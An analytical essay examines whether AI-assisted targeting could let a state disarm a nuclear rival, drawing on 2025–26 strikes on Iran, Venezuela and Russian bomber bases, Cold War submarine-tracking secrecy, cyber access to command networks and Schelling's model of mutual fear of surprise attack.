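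Engineers sometimes get a complicated thing right the first time. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test of the design, because experiments on its parts had left physicists with little doubt that it would work. NASA launched the James Webb Space Telescope with 344 points at which a single failure could have ended the mission, and it unfolded successfully. So an operation with hundreds of steps can succeed on the first attempt. But NASA owned every part of the telescope and could test each one for years, and no opponent was altering it in the meantime. NASA could also accept a risk of failure that would be unacceptable in an attempt to disarm a nuclear rival. If each of the 344 points had been 99.9% reliable, the chance of success would have been 71%.

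A simulation is much more useful for rejecting a plan than for approving one. If it shows a way for 20 launchers to escape, and officers confirm that this could really happen, the plan has a serious flaw even if the simulation is otherwise poor. When a simulation reveals no flaws, either the plan is sound or the simulation has left something out. Better simulations, used honestly, would therefore probably lead planners to reject many plans for disarming strikes.

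A leader might decide to trust the AI system instead of examining the simulation. If the system had made 1,000 forecasts about military matters and every one had come true, the rule of three would put its error rate below 0.3%. That figure holds only if a forecast about the disarming strike is of the same kind as the other 1,000, so the Marshall Islands argument applies here too. Even so, only an unusually careful leader would resist relying on such a record. The modellers would know where the guesses were, but the person presenting the record would probably be a senior official one or two steps removed from them, and MacKenzie found the most confidence among people at that distance.

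## What do recent strikes on leaders and weapons show?

Four surprise attacks between June 2025 and February 2026 tested large parts of a kill chain against real opponents. Israel and the United States attacked Iran twice, Ukraine attacked Russia's bomber bases, and the United States seized the president of Venezuela. All four began well for the attacker, and officials or journalists credited AI with some role in each. Only Ukraine attacked the forces of a nuclear power, and it was not trying to disarm Russia.

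### Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei.

Israel was responsible for killing Iran's leaders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026), based on interviews with anonymous security officials, describes years of preparation. Israeli agencies recruited insiders and broke into street cameras, payment systems and the hubs that carry Iran's internet traffic. For much of the year before the war, they tracked the almost weekly meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers. The joint war plan included a strike on this group in the opening barrage. When Israel learned at the last minute that a meeting had moved from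 the evening to the morning, the planners moved the attack too. The strike killed Khamenei, the defence minister, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and at least a dozen other senior figures. By late March, the Israeli military counted more than 250 further deaths among senior officials.

Israel had also fought Iran for 12 days the previous June, which gave it a kind of rehearsal that a disarming strike can never have.

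*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven identified the unit best placed to hit each target and drafted options for the attack. Press reports summarised by The Decoder say the system also suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them. Claude's contribution is less clear. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used it to select targets. Israel has its own classified AI platform, which officials say searches the stolen data for clues to leaders' movements, but they have published nothing that would let outsiders measure its contribution.

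The attackers missed some of the people they might have killed. Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who succeeded him, was at the compound and survived, badly injured, partly because he had stepped into the garden. In early March Israel destroyed a building in Qom where it expected dozens of clerics to meet to choose the new leader, but they had met online instead. An Israeli official said afterwards that the aim was only to stop the meeting. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that more militant subordinates had often replaced those killed.

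Iran's missiles proved harder to eliminate than its leaders. The White House said American forces had hit more than 2,000 command targets and 1,500 air defence targets by early April. In July the American commander reportedly told Washington that his target list "had been mostly exhausted". Yet in November American intelligence put Iran's arsenal at between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). That is about half of what Iran had before the war, according to i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026). An attacker can list only the targets it has found, so it may exhaust its list while the enemy still has weapons.

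These figures don't show what share of the missiles survived the bombing, because Iran fired many of them and built others. It probably also added Russian-made weapons during a truce in the spring, according to Bloomberg's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026). The uncertainty in the count matters more here. After nine months of war, much of it with hostile aircraft overhead, the high estimate was 1,000 missiles above the low one, and officials still had low confidence in that range. Nuclear missiles should be easier to count because they are fewer and have special guards and storage sites, but a planner trying to disarm a rival would need an exact count.

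Retaliation never stopped for long. In June, two months into the truce, *Trump's Iran ceasefire is starting to look like a countdown to war* (Crissy, 2026) described Iranian attacks on bases in the Gulf and missile fire towards Israel. By July the two sides were trading strikes again (ABC News, *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down*, 2026). On 4 December commercial tankers were still coming under attack in the Strait of Hormuz (CBS News, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*), and the United States was blockading Iran's ports. The campaign had also used up nearly all of the American forces' long-range missiles by August, according to officials cited by CBS News (*U.S. has used nearly all its stockpile of long-range missiles*, 2026).

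### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead, including 168 children.

Within two weeks, a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). The site had once belonged to a military base, and the American targeting data still didn't show that it had become a school. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts that information about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development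 platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

AI's role in the error remains unclear. Klare says the preliminary assessment found that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but officials told The New York Times that the mistake was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology". The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

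If the reporting is right, Minab is a clear case of a common-cause failure, because the single decision to go ahead despite the warnings exposed every target with old data to the same mistake. That mistake put a school on the target list, and in a disarming strike it could cause planners to miss weapons in a garage that was empty when somebody last checked.

Leaders also need honest reports of what failed. The Defense Intelligence Agency usually makes a detailed final review after an important strike, but by early July nobody had ordered one for Minab. One of Cohen's sources blames a dispute in 2025, when the agency's assessment contradicted the president's claim that American bombing had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. Another official says the formal investigation took the review's place. Both explanations may be partly true, but an intelligence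 agency that has seen its director fired has less reason to tell a president that a plan for a disarming strike won't work.

### Venezuela, January 2026

On 3 January 2026 American troops flew into Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and took them to a warship. The raid on one house used more than 150 aircraft. According to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the American president approved the raid at 10:46 pm in Washington, and the force reached the compound at 1:01 am (Fortune, 2026).

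The troops could rehearse almost all of what they had to do. According to Dawn's *Mock house, CIA source and Special Forces* (2026), they built an exact replica of Maduro's safe house and practised entering it. A small CIA team had been in the country since August. Navy Times (2026) reported that intelligence officers learned where Maduro slept, what he ate and details about his pets. Defense One's *How 'Absolute Resolve' harnessed 150 aircraft and more* (2026) describes months of intense rehearsal to coordinate the aircraft and troops. Once ready, the force waited four days for the weather to clear.

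AI's role in the Maduro raid is much less clear than its role in Iran. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said the military used Claude during the operation itself as well as in the preparations, but Axios could not confirm what Claude did. Reuters could not immediately verify an earlier report that the military had used Claude at all. Nothing public suggests that the raid depended on it.

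No Americans died, and Venezuela did not seriously retaliate. The raiders left most of the government in place, and Maduro's vice-president took over. Washington could accept this because it wanted Maduro and had further strikes ready if others resisted. The Boston Globe's *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026) says the US president held back a second wave because he thought it would be unnecessary.

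### June 2025: Iran and the Russian bomber bases

Israel opened its 12-day war on 13 June 2025 by killing many of Iran's senior commanders in their homes and offices. Its intelligence on some of them was good enough to redirect missiles in flight. When Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, moved from an office to a nearby apartment, Israel redirected the missile that was already on its way. The Philadelphia Inquirer presents these strikes as an early look at the new AI platform, again relying on Israeli officials' accounts.

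On 22 June American B-2 bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional bombs on two Iranian nuclear sites. This may be the most thoroughly prepared attack on record. General Caine said that two specialists had studied the buried plant at Fordow for more than 15 years, and that the programme had tested the bombs repeatedly and used enormous amounts of supercomputer time. The target was fixed and its location known. Even so, American agencies disagreed afterwards about how much the bombs had destroyed, and international inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. During the war Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. It also fired a salvo at an American base in Qatar after giving warning.

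Ukraine's attack on 1 June 2025 is more relevant because it targeted bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and released them near air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and took a year and a half to prepare.

Human pilots steered the drones through Russian mobile networks. The security service said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to finish the flight along a planned route, but did not say how many. Ukrainian officials also said that they had trained recognition software on old Soviet bombers in a museum. This was sensible, but it resembles the tests in which engineers photograph their own trucks. The training worked because the real bombers looked like the museum's and stood in the open.

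Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, or about a third of Russia's cruise missile carriers. American officials estimated that around 20 were hit and ten destroyed. Ukraine planned to strike five bases, but one truck caught fire before its drones could reach the base in the far east, and satellite pictures showed destroyed bombers at only two of the other four. This was an excellent result for a country without bombers of its own. Even by Ukraine's count, though, the attack left about two-thirds of the bombers unharmed, and it did not touch Russia's silos, mobile launchers or submarines.

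Russia answered five days later with more than 400 drones and 40 missiles, though it was already bombarding Ukraine most nights. Under its published policy, Russia may use nuclear weapons in response to attacks that could disrupt its nuclear retaliation. It did not do so, likely in part because its ability to retaliate was never in doubt.

### Before the software: 1991 and 2003

Two failures from earlier wars show how much has changed.

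In January 1991 Iraq began firing Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. The American-led coalition controlled the air and sent aircraft after the launchers day and night for about six weeks. It had no useful rehearsal and underestimated how quickly crews could fire and drive away. Iraq launched about 88 missiles in all. Pilots and special forces reported destroying around 100 mobile launchers, more than Iraq is thought to have owned. The US Air Force's own survey of the war later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one. Many of the targets were decoys or ordinary trucks. Pilots on patrol spotted signs of a launcher 42 times, but located it well enough to release a weapon only eight times.

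Even so, Iraq went from firing about five missiles a day early in the war to between one and two a day afterwards, probably in part because the hunt made crews spend more time hiding. That reduction is a real gain for a state defending its cities against conventional missiles, but it would be much less valuable against nuclear ones.

In March 2003 the United States opened its invasion of Iraq by trying to kill Saddam Hussein. Informants placed him at a farm near Baghdad, and within hours two stealth aircraft and about 40 cruise missiles had struck it, but he was not there. On 7 April a bomber attacked a Baghdad neighbourhood about 45 minutes after another tip, killing civilians but not Saddam. Human Rights Watch counted 50 acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion, all of which missed their intended targets. American soldiers caught Saddam in December, in a hole near Tikrit.

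The 2003 strikes failed because of poor intelligence. The bombs were accurate, and aircraft struck the farm within hours of a tip and the neighbourhood about 45 minutes after another.

### The optimist's reading

An optimist about AI would start from the contrast between 2003 and 2026. In 2003 the United States, with the world's strongest military, tried 50 times to kill Iraqi leaders and failed every time, even though it was about to occupy their capital. In 2026 Israel, a much smaller power, killed Iran's supreme leader and most of his senior commanders in one morning. Craig Jones, a scholar of war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that without AI this would have been "impossible, or almost impossible, to do in that way". Raz Zimmt, who once served in Israeli military intelligence, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the data had always been available, but that nobody could process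 it all before. If he is right, the main obstacle was processing the data, and AI removed it.

The Venezuelan raid supports a related claim, that a modern military can carry out a complicated surprise operation with thousands of people and 150 aircraft on the first attempt. The New Republic reports that military experts on both sides of American politics praised the opening of the Iran campaign as "exquisite". It raises the concern that commanders will now apply the same methods to stopping nuclear missiles before launch, which the Pentagon calls "left of launch".

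This reading is partly right. Militaries can now find individual people far more easily and strike a target much sooner after finding it. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* identifies the scale and pace of the strikes as what is new. By March, the strikes had shown that militaries could use AI well enough to matter in a war.

How much AI contributed to this success is less clear. The comparison with 2003 favors the recent campaigns because Israel has published its kills but not its failed attempts, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. Israel was also good at killing leaders before it had the new platform. In 2024 it killed a visiting Hamas leader with a bomb hidden in a Tehran guesthouse, an operation that depended mainly on agents who could get into the building. AI systems are also limited to searching the data that spies and hackers collect.

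Khamenei and his advisers also made the strike easy by meeting above ground in central Tehran, even though negotiations had broken off, the United States had just completed its largest military build-up in the region in two decades, and there were tunnels and bunkers under the compound. A month later, Israeli officials were still amazed, and one said that nobody could explain it.

### Would it work against a nuclear rival?

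The operations had several advantages that an attacker would lose against a major nuclear power.

| Operation | Could the attacker try again? | Did it control the air? | Did it mass forces openly? | Could it tolerate the survivors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2026 | Yes, for months | Yes, soon after the start | Yes | Yes, at a high price |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Yes, with a second wave | Yes, for a few hours | Yes | Yes |
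| Iran, June 2025 | Yes, and it did in 2026 | Yes, within days | Only in part | Yes |
| Russian bomber bases, June 2025 | Not by the same method | No | No | Yes, it was already at war |
| Iraqi missiles, 1991 | Yes, every day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iraqi leaders, 2003 | Yes, 50 times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disarming a major nuclear power | Probably not | No | Not without giving warning | No, except perhaps in a nuclear war that had already begun |

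An attacker who can try again can choose when to strike, as well as recover from mistakes. Waiting for an opening helps much more against one target than against many. Suppose a leader spends one day in ten somewhere that an enemy can find him. An attacker who is ready to strike on any day has a 96% chance of an opening within a month. If a rival instead has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker can locate each of them on one day in ten, independently of the others, the attacker could locate all ten on the same day only about once in ten billion days.

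In practice, nuclear forces are not exposed independently of one another. Several submarines may be in port at once, and a clever attacker would wait for a quiet holiday. Even so, an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power needs every crew to be careless at the same time, whereas Israel watched one group of men for a year and struck when they were careless.

Iran's leaders were also unusually easy to spy on. When the regime restricted its guards' use of mobile phones, Israeli officials called this only a temporary setback, because a guard checks his phone as soon as his shift ends. "Nobody can live in a bubble," one said. Missile submarine crews, by contrast, are nearly isolated for months at a time.

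Control of the air let Israel keep drones over Iran all day and send jets against whatever the drones found. Israel's missiles could also change course in flight when a target moved, as in the Hajizadeh strike. Russia and China have dense air defences, and some of their launchers are thousands of kilometres inland, so an attacker would have to rely mainly on satellites to find the launchers and on ballistic missiles to hit them. The warheads on today's ballistic missiles generally can't turn to follow a launcher that has driven off since the missile was fired.

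The open build-ups are the best evidence for the optimist. Both Maduro and Khamenei had months of warning, and neither protected himself well enough. According to Open Forum's *How it went down* (2026), the American build-up around Venezuela had begun in the autumn. So an attacker that cannot hide its preparations may still surprise its target with the timing of the strike. But neither man had a nuclear force to put on alert. Ukraine kept its preparations secret, but it could smuggle in only 117 drones.

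All six attackers could also tolerate the damage from whatever they missed, and this matters more than the other differences. In June 2025 more than 500 Iranian missiles killed about 30 people, or about one person for every 17 missiles. A single nuclear warhead on Tel Aviv would probably have killed many thousands of times as many people as the average Iranian missile. A conventional campaign that destroys half of an enemy's missiles can be a success, but an attacker that destroyed only half of Russia's or China's nuclear missiles would probably lose most of its own large cities.

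Israel killed Iran's top leader and most of those around him. This was the most successful part of the Iran campaign, but it did not achieve the aim of a decapitation strike, because Iran kept shooting. The Revolutionary Guards had spent years preparing regional commands to fight on if they lost contact with Tehran. Nuclear states have made similar arrangements for their nuclear forces.

The lessons apply best to a state with few nuclear weapons, weak air defences and a government full of informers. If Iran had owned five crude warheads in February 2026, and Israel had known where they were, the opening barrage might well have destroyed them all. Planners in Washington will probably think of North Korea, which has more than five warheads and is much harder to spy on than Iran. A North Korean law adopted in 2022 requires the country's forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately"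 if an attack endangers their command system.

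## Could the preparations be kept secret?

A nuclear power that noticed preparations for a disarming strike could scatter its launchers, send more submarines to sea or rebuild its command networks. Any of these might ruin the plan, so the attacker would want to keep its preparations secret. Some would be fairly easy to hide, but others would be close to impossible.

### What a rival could see

New hardware is the hardest thing to hide. Commercial satellites photograph radar sites and shipyards, and amateur astronomers track even secret satellites. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that some of the sensors in an ocean network would have to be in contested waters, where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also pull one up and take it apart.

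Rivals already react to much smaller signs. CSIS's *Advanced Situational Awareness and Implications for Integrated Deterrence* describes China's objections to an American missile-defence battery in South Korea. The interceptors reach only 200 kilometres, and their stated purpose is to stop North Korean missiles. China seems more worried about the battery's radar, which might gather data on Chinese missile tests. CSIS also links China's growing arsenal and Russia's hypersonic weapons to fear of American sensors and missile defences. Both states had other reasons to modernise, but either would very likely react if a rival began filling an ocean with sensors.

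The attacker would also have to move its forces into position. Many of the US Navy's attack submarines are in port at any one time. Following every Russian and Chinese missile submarine at once would probably require sending out far more of them than usual, and anyone could count the empty berths in commercial satellite images.

A large exercise might hide the preparations. Egypt held repeated exercises along the Suez Canal before it attacked across the canal in October 1973, and Israel mistook the real build-up for another exercise. But Israel relied on reservists, and calling them up every time was impractical. A nuclear power can respond to each exercise more easily, by sending one more submarine to sea or moving its launchers out of their garages.

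### What better software would leave hidden

If a new AI model found far more launchers in satellite pictures and intercepted signals that the attacker already had, the attacker would need no new satellites or ships. Winter-Levy conceded to 80,000 Hours that such an advance could be "relatively invisible" to adversaries. It could open a bigger window of opportunity than a build-up of sensors would, because the rival might not know there was anything to respond to.

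A disarming capability would have the best chance of staying secret if it depended on software. A rival would probably know that the work was going on, because the American military talks about it. In July 2021 the command that defends North America ran experiments that combined a global network of sensors with AI, and its general promoted the results in public. But the rival could not learn from any of this how well the software works.

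The least visible plan would combine new software with missiles that are already on alert. It might work against silos and road-mobile launchers, but it would do little against submarines in the open ocean, because the attacker would still need ships, aircraft or submarines near enough to sink them. So a plan with almost no outward signs is most plausible against a state that keeps few or no missile submarines on patrol.

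### Practising without being noticed

The attacker also has to test the plan, and the most realistic tests are often the ones a rival is most likely to notice.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each realistic trial, such as following a real submarine or probing a real network, has an independent 2% chance of exposing the programme. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that something works 99% of the time. The chance that all 300 stay secret is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

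The attacker could replace most of the realistic trials with simulations. The table assumes that simulations carry no risk of exposure and that every realistic trial succeeds.

| Realistic trials | Simulated trials | Chance of staying secret | Failure rate that the realistic trials cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 100 | 200 | 13% | 3% |
| 30 | 270 | 55% | 10% |
| 10 | 290 | 82% | 26% |

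With 30 realistic trials, the attacker has a 55% chance of keeping the secret but would depend on the simulations for any confidence beyond 90%. Halving the failure rate that the trials can rule out takes twice as many trials. Doubling the trials squares the chance of staying secret, so 60 trials would lower it to 30%.

The result depends heavily on the 2% risk of detection per trial. To have a 90% chance of keeping 300 trials secret, the attacker would need a risk of no more than about one in 2,850 per trial. Some tests might well be that safe. Software can predict where a launcher will be at noon, and a satellite that was going to pass overhead anyway can check the prediction without the rival noticing. These tests can't check predictions about launchers that the satellite never sees, but the attacker can run thousands of them. The trade-off between testing and secrecy is much harsher for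 anything that involves close contact with the rival's forces or systems, such as trailing submarines, jamming radios or breaking into networks.

Treating the trials as independent is also generous, because a single spy could expose all 300 at once. That danger grows with time and with the number of people who know. If the chance of a serious leak is 5% a year, a ten-year programme has only about a 60% chance of staying secret throughout.

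Even if strict secrecy held, it would stop most of the people involved in a disarming strike from learning to work together. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that a weapon system that nobody outside the programme knows about tends to underperform, because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe the same problem among planners. Even in classified war games, many players lack clearance for the most secret programmes, so the organisers ask them to trust that these exist and will work. One American wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". Very few officials can see all the secret programmes, and those few are senior and busy.

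### When states hide a capability and when they show it

The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once the enemy learns of them. A method of getting into the enemy's computers may be one, unlike a new tank, which still works after the enemy has read about it.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that two things mainly determine whether a state reveals a secret military capability in peacetime. One is how unique the capability is, since a state with other ways to do the same job loses less if the rival counters one of them. The other is how easily the rival could respond. A state will most readily reveal a capability that it could replace and that the rival would take years to counter, and it will hide a unique one that the rival could counter quickly.

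Two American decisions from the 1980s illustrate the extremes of how much a state can lose by revealing a secret capability. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Moscow lied about how it had happened. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove it. The Soviets then knew that Americans were listening, but the United States had other sources, and the Soviet air defence forces were too resistant to change to overhaul their communications quickly. Canopy Wing, by contrast, was an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of the nuclear forces. Green and Long think concealing it was an easy choice, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly cheaply.

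In the 2021 International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Long sees most of the benefit of revealing a capability in peacetime, when a state can use what it reveals to influence what its rival builds. In a major war, a state will simply use what it has. Revealing a capability in a crisis may make the rival back down, but the rival can then repair its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later.

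By this logic, a state that could disarm a major nuclear power would almost certainly keep that ability secret, because no capability would be more unique and many of the countermeasures are cheap.

### How the US Navy lost its secret

The best-documented test of these ideas took place at sea. In the 1960s the US Navy became very good at finding and following Soviet missile submarines, which had to patrol fairly close to American shores because their missiles had a short range. In *The Third Battle*, Cote (2000) calls the years from 1960 to 1980 "the Happy Time" for American submarine hunters.

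US officials guarded this success closely. According to Long on the International Security podcast, they believed that tracking the submarines gave them warning of a major war that few other sources could provide. They also expected the Soviets to fix the problem fairly easily once they understood it.

John Walker, an American sailor, sold information to Moscow for nearly two decades and recruited members of his own family, as The National Interest's *Victor III* recounts. His spy ring revealed to the Soviets how vulnerable their submarines were. The American public heard nothing about it, and the US government took a while to work out exactly what had happened, so American commanders may have relied for some time on a secret they no longer had. An attacker in that position could launch a disarming strike against weaknesses that its rival had already fixed.

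The Soviet response was slow and very expensive. After some odd interim solutions, the Soviets built missiles with a much longer range and kept their submarines in bastions near home. Long presents this as a reaction to Walker's information. Holmes puts more weight on missile technology, which let the Soviet navy act on an old preference for defence, so Moscow might eventually have moved its submarines without any spies. The Naval Submarine League's *Innovation in the U.S. Navy's Silent Cold War Struggle with Soviet Submarine*, a review of Cote's study, counts a second major blow to the American effort, the Japanese company Toshiba's sale to the Soviets of an advanced milling machine that helped them make quieter propellers.

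The Americans recovered some of their advantage with secrets of their own. For years they had assumed that Soviet admirals planned to fight over the Atlantic shipping lanes, much as American admirals would have done. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how new sources in the late 1970s, mostly intercepted signals but also some human spies, gave the US Navy a view of Soviet planning at the highest level. These sources confirmed what a few analysts had already inferred from published Soviet writings, that the Soviet navy's first task in a war would be to protect its missile submarines. At first only a handful of senior officials could see this material. Small groups of officers on the main fleet staffs, which would have had to use it in a war, did not get access until 1982.

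In the 1980s American admirals began to talk openly, including to Congress, about their ability to threaten Soviet missile submarines. They had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if they knew how vulnerable their fleet was. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American industrial power and convince them it was too high to climb. The admirals may have been overconfident, since Cote describes the same decade as one of "acoustic parity". Both views could be right if the newest Soviet submarines were quiet and most of the fleet was not.

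Outside experts learned about American efforts to track submarines and mobile missiles much later than the Soviets did. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that these efforts were far more successful than most analysts believed, both during and after the Cold War. Anyone judging today's capabilities from public sources should therefore be cautious, because those sources may make hidden forces look safer than they are.

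### Inside a rival's command network

Secret access to a rival's nuclear command network would be even easier to lose than the navy's ability to track Soviet submarines, because a technician can sometimes fix a software vulnerability in an afternoon, whereas the Soviets needed years to redesign their submarines.

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, contrast cyber operations with nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders lost little by parading their missiles through Red Square and letting American satellites photograph their bases, because knowing about a missile doesn't do much to help anyone stop it. An attacker with access to a command network, however, can prove it only by giving details that the target could use to close the gap. If it gives less detail, the threat looks like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the "cyber commitment problem". Their example is Stuxnet, which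 took years to develop and which engineers patched against within weeks of its discovery.

An attacker could reveal its access to the target's network and make demands if it had several ways in, or if it had hidden its software in equipment that the target could not replace in time. But the target could go back on any agreement once it had repaired the network.

The attacker would also need to keep its access for a long time. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that an operation against nuclear command would involve lengthy reconnaissance, expert knowledge of the particular systems, rehearsals, and some idea of how the target's personnel would cope when their equipment failed. The attacker must keep checking and updating its software, and each contact may leave a trace. Even if the chance of discovery were only 1% a month, the target would have about a 45% chance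 of finding the intrusion within five years.

The risk of discovery would probably be highest in a crisis, when the defenders would be searching hardest and the attackers would want to confirm that their access still worked. Discovery would also do the most harm then, because the target might conclude that an attack was about to begin. Lindsay explains that the target can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, since both begin with the same methods. Even an intruder that only wanted to reassure itself about the other side's forces would look as if it were preparing to attack.

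An attacker that waits for war to start can lose its access, because the target's networks change once fighting begins. Parts of them break, and operators switch to methods they have held in reserve. The attacker may therefore feel pressure to use its access early.

An East German intelligence officer obtained documents even on the Canopy Wing programme, and Green and Long think the Soviets may have fixed the weaknesses in their nuclear command by the mid-1980s. Human spies betrayed both of the best-known American secrets of this kind. These two cases are weaker evidence than they seem of how often such secrets leak, because outsiders seldom hear about the ones that don't.

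### An advantage that the attacker cannot mention

If the attacker learns how to disarm its rival and keeps this secret, it cannot use the knowledge to make demands, because the rival will bargain as though all its weapons still worked. Gartzke and Lindsay think this makes war more likely. In a confrontation, the attacker sees no need to back down, and neither does the rival, which is wrongly confident. An ally that relies on the rival for protection might take reckless risks for the same reason.

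Lindsay lists 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and considers this one the most dangerous, because it doesn't require anybody to panic or make a mistake. It is most worrying when a strong cyber power faces a state with a small arsenal and weak defences, as with the United States and North Korea. The argument is mostly theoretical, though. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a study based on war games, notes that researchers still have no large database of real attacks on nuclear command systems. The attacker could also overestimate its own secret capability, which Lindsay lists as a separate danger.

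The attacker could instead announce what it can do, but the rival might not believe it. Green and Long recall the American general in the film *Dr. Strangelove* who dismisses the Soviet doomsday machine as "an obvious commie trick". If the rival did believe the announcement, it might start fixing the vulnerability.

Green and Long suggest a middle course: a state shows what a capability can do but lies about how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets see that the technology was real while feeding them misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth.

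This would be much harder with a disarming capability. Soviet engineers had to understand stealth before they could defeat it. A government that received a map of where all its launchers had been the previous night could move them more often, add decoys and send more submarines to sea, even without knowing how the attacker had found them.

This is a problem for the idea that superintelligence could leave a state's rivals "subject to its will", as Hendrycks and colleagues put it. To obey out of fear of a disarming strike, a rival would have to know that the leading state could carry one out and still be unable to do anything about it. American admirals thought they had something like that advantage in the 1980s, but only over Soviet submarines, and only because the Soviet Union was slow to build better ones.

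A rival can also take precautions without any evidence of the preparations. Gartzke and Lindsay expect nuclear powers to realise gradually that somebody may have broken into their networks, whether or not anybody has. They also think that a state whose network has been compromised will usually underestimate the damage. Still, a government that distrusts its computers can keep some radios and written orders that don't depend on them, and one that fears new software can build decoys before it learns whether the software works. Such precautions reduce the value of an undetected breakthrough but are unlikely to eliminate it.

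### Is it getting harder to keep secrets?

Ernest Herold, a former NATO official who also worked for IBM, told the International Security podcast that theft over the internet had made secrets harder to keep, citing China's reported theft of data on the American F-35 fighter. Long was less sure, and pointed out that the Walker spy ring had not needed the internet. A state that knows about a thief can also plant false information, so the thief can't be certain that what it has stolen is true.

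The military's dependence on private AI companies probably adds to the risk of leaks, because the companies' staff know a good deal about what the models can do. Herold thinks that technology firms start from a culture of open standards, though they learn secrecy quickly once they work with the military. After the raid on Caracas, journalists soon learned that the military had reportedly used Claude, but not what Claude had done. A rival might expect to find out roughly as much about an AI system for a disarming strike.

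Commercial satellites help both sides. The attacker gets more pictures of launchers, and a defender without good satellites of its own can buy pictures of the attacker's ports and airfields. An American company might stop selling these pictures in a crisis, but a sudden halt would itself be a warning.

AI should make it easier to notice preparations that are too scattered for human analysts to connect. The KGB tried to do this by hand. From 1981 it ran a large intelligence effort called Operation RYaN to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, according to IDA, an American defence research institute. Each day, a modern version could combine pictures of ports with shipping records, job advertisements and changes in radio traffic. An attacker could run similar software on its own activities to see which of them might reveal its plans. But it would have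 to hide the signs left by several large organisations, and the defender might need to find only a few of those signs.

The defender's main difficulty would be false alarms. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rival is preparing to strike in a given month. The defender's software raises an alarm in 90% of the months when the rival is preparing to strike and in 1% of the months when it isn't. When the alarm sounds, there is only about an 8% chance that the rival is preparing to strike. Officers who had investigated several alarms and found nothing might be slow to act on a real one.

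## Would a threatened state strike first?

A government that believes its rival is preparing a disarming strike might attack before the preparations are complete. The rival would then have provoked the nuclear attack that it hoped to prevent. The danger depends on how vulnerable the threatened government thinks its weapons are and what else it can do to protect them.

### The householder and the burglar

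Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could still reason their way into a war. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think that.

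Schelling's first attempt to model this spiral did not produce the expected result, in which each layer of suspicion adds to the danger.

In his example, each side scores 1 if there is no war and 0 if both attack at once. A side that attacks by surprise scores 0.5 and its victim scores −0.5, so each side prefers peace even to a successful surprise attack. Each side also has some known chance of attacking anyway, through madness, miscalculation or accident. If that chance is below 50% for both sides, neither has a reason to strike first, and because both know this, fear of each other's fear doesn't give them one. If it is above 50% for either side, its opponent should strike at once, and that side, expecting the attack, should strike too.

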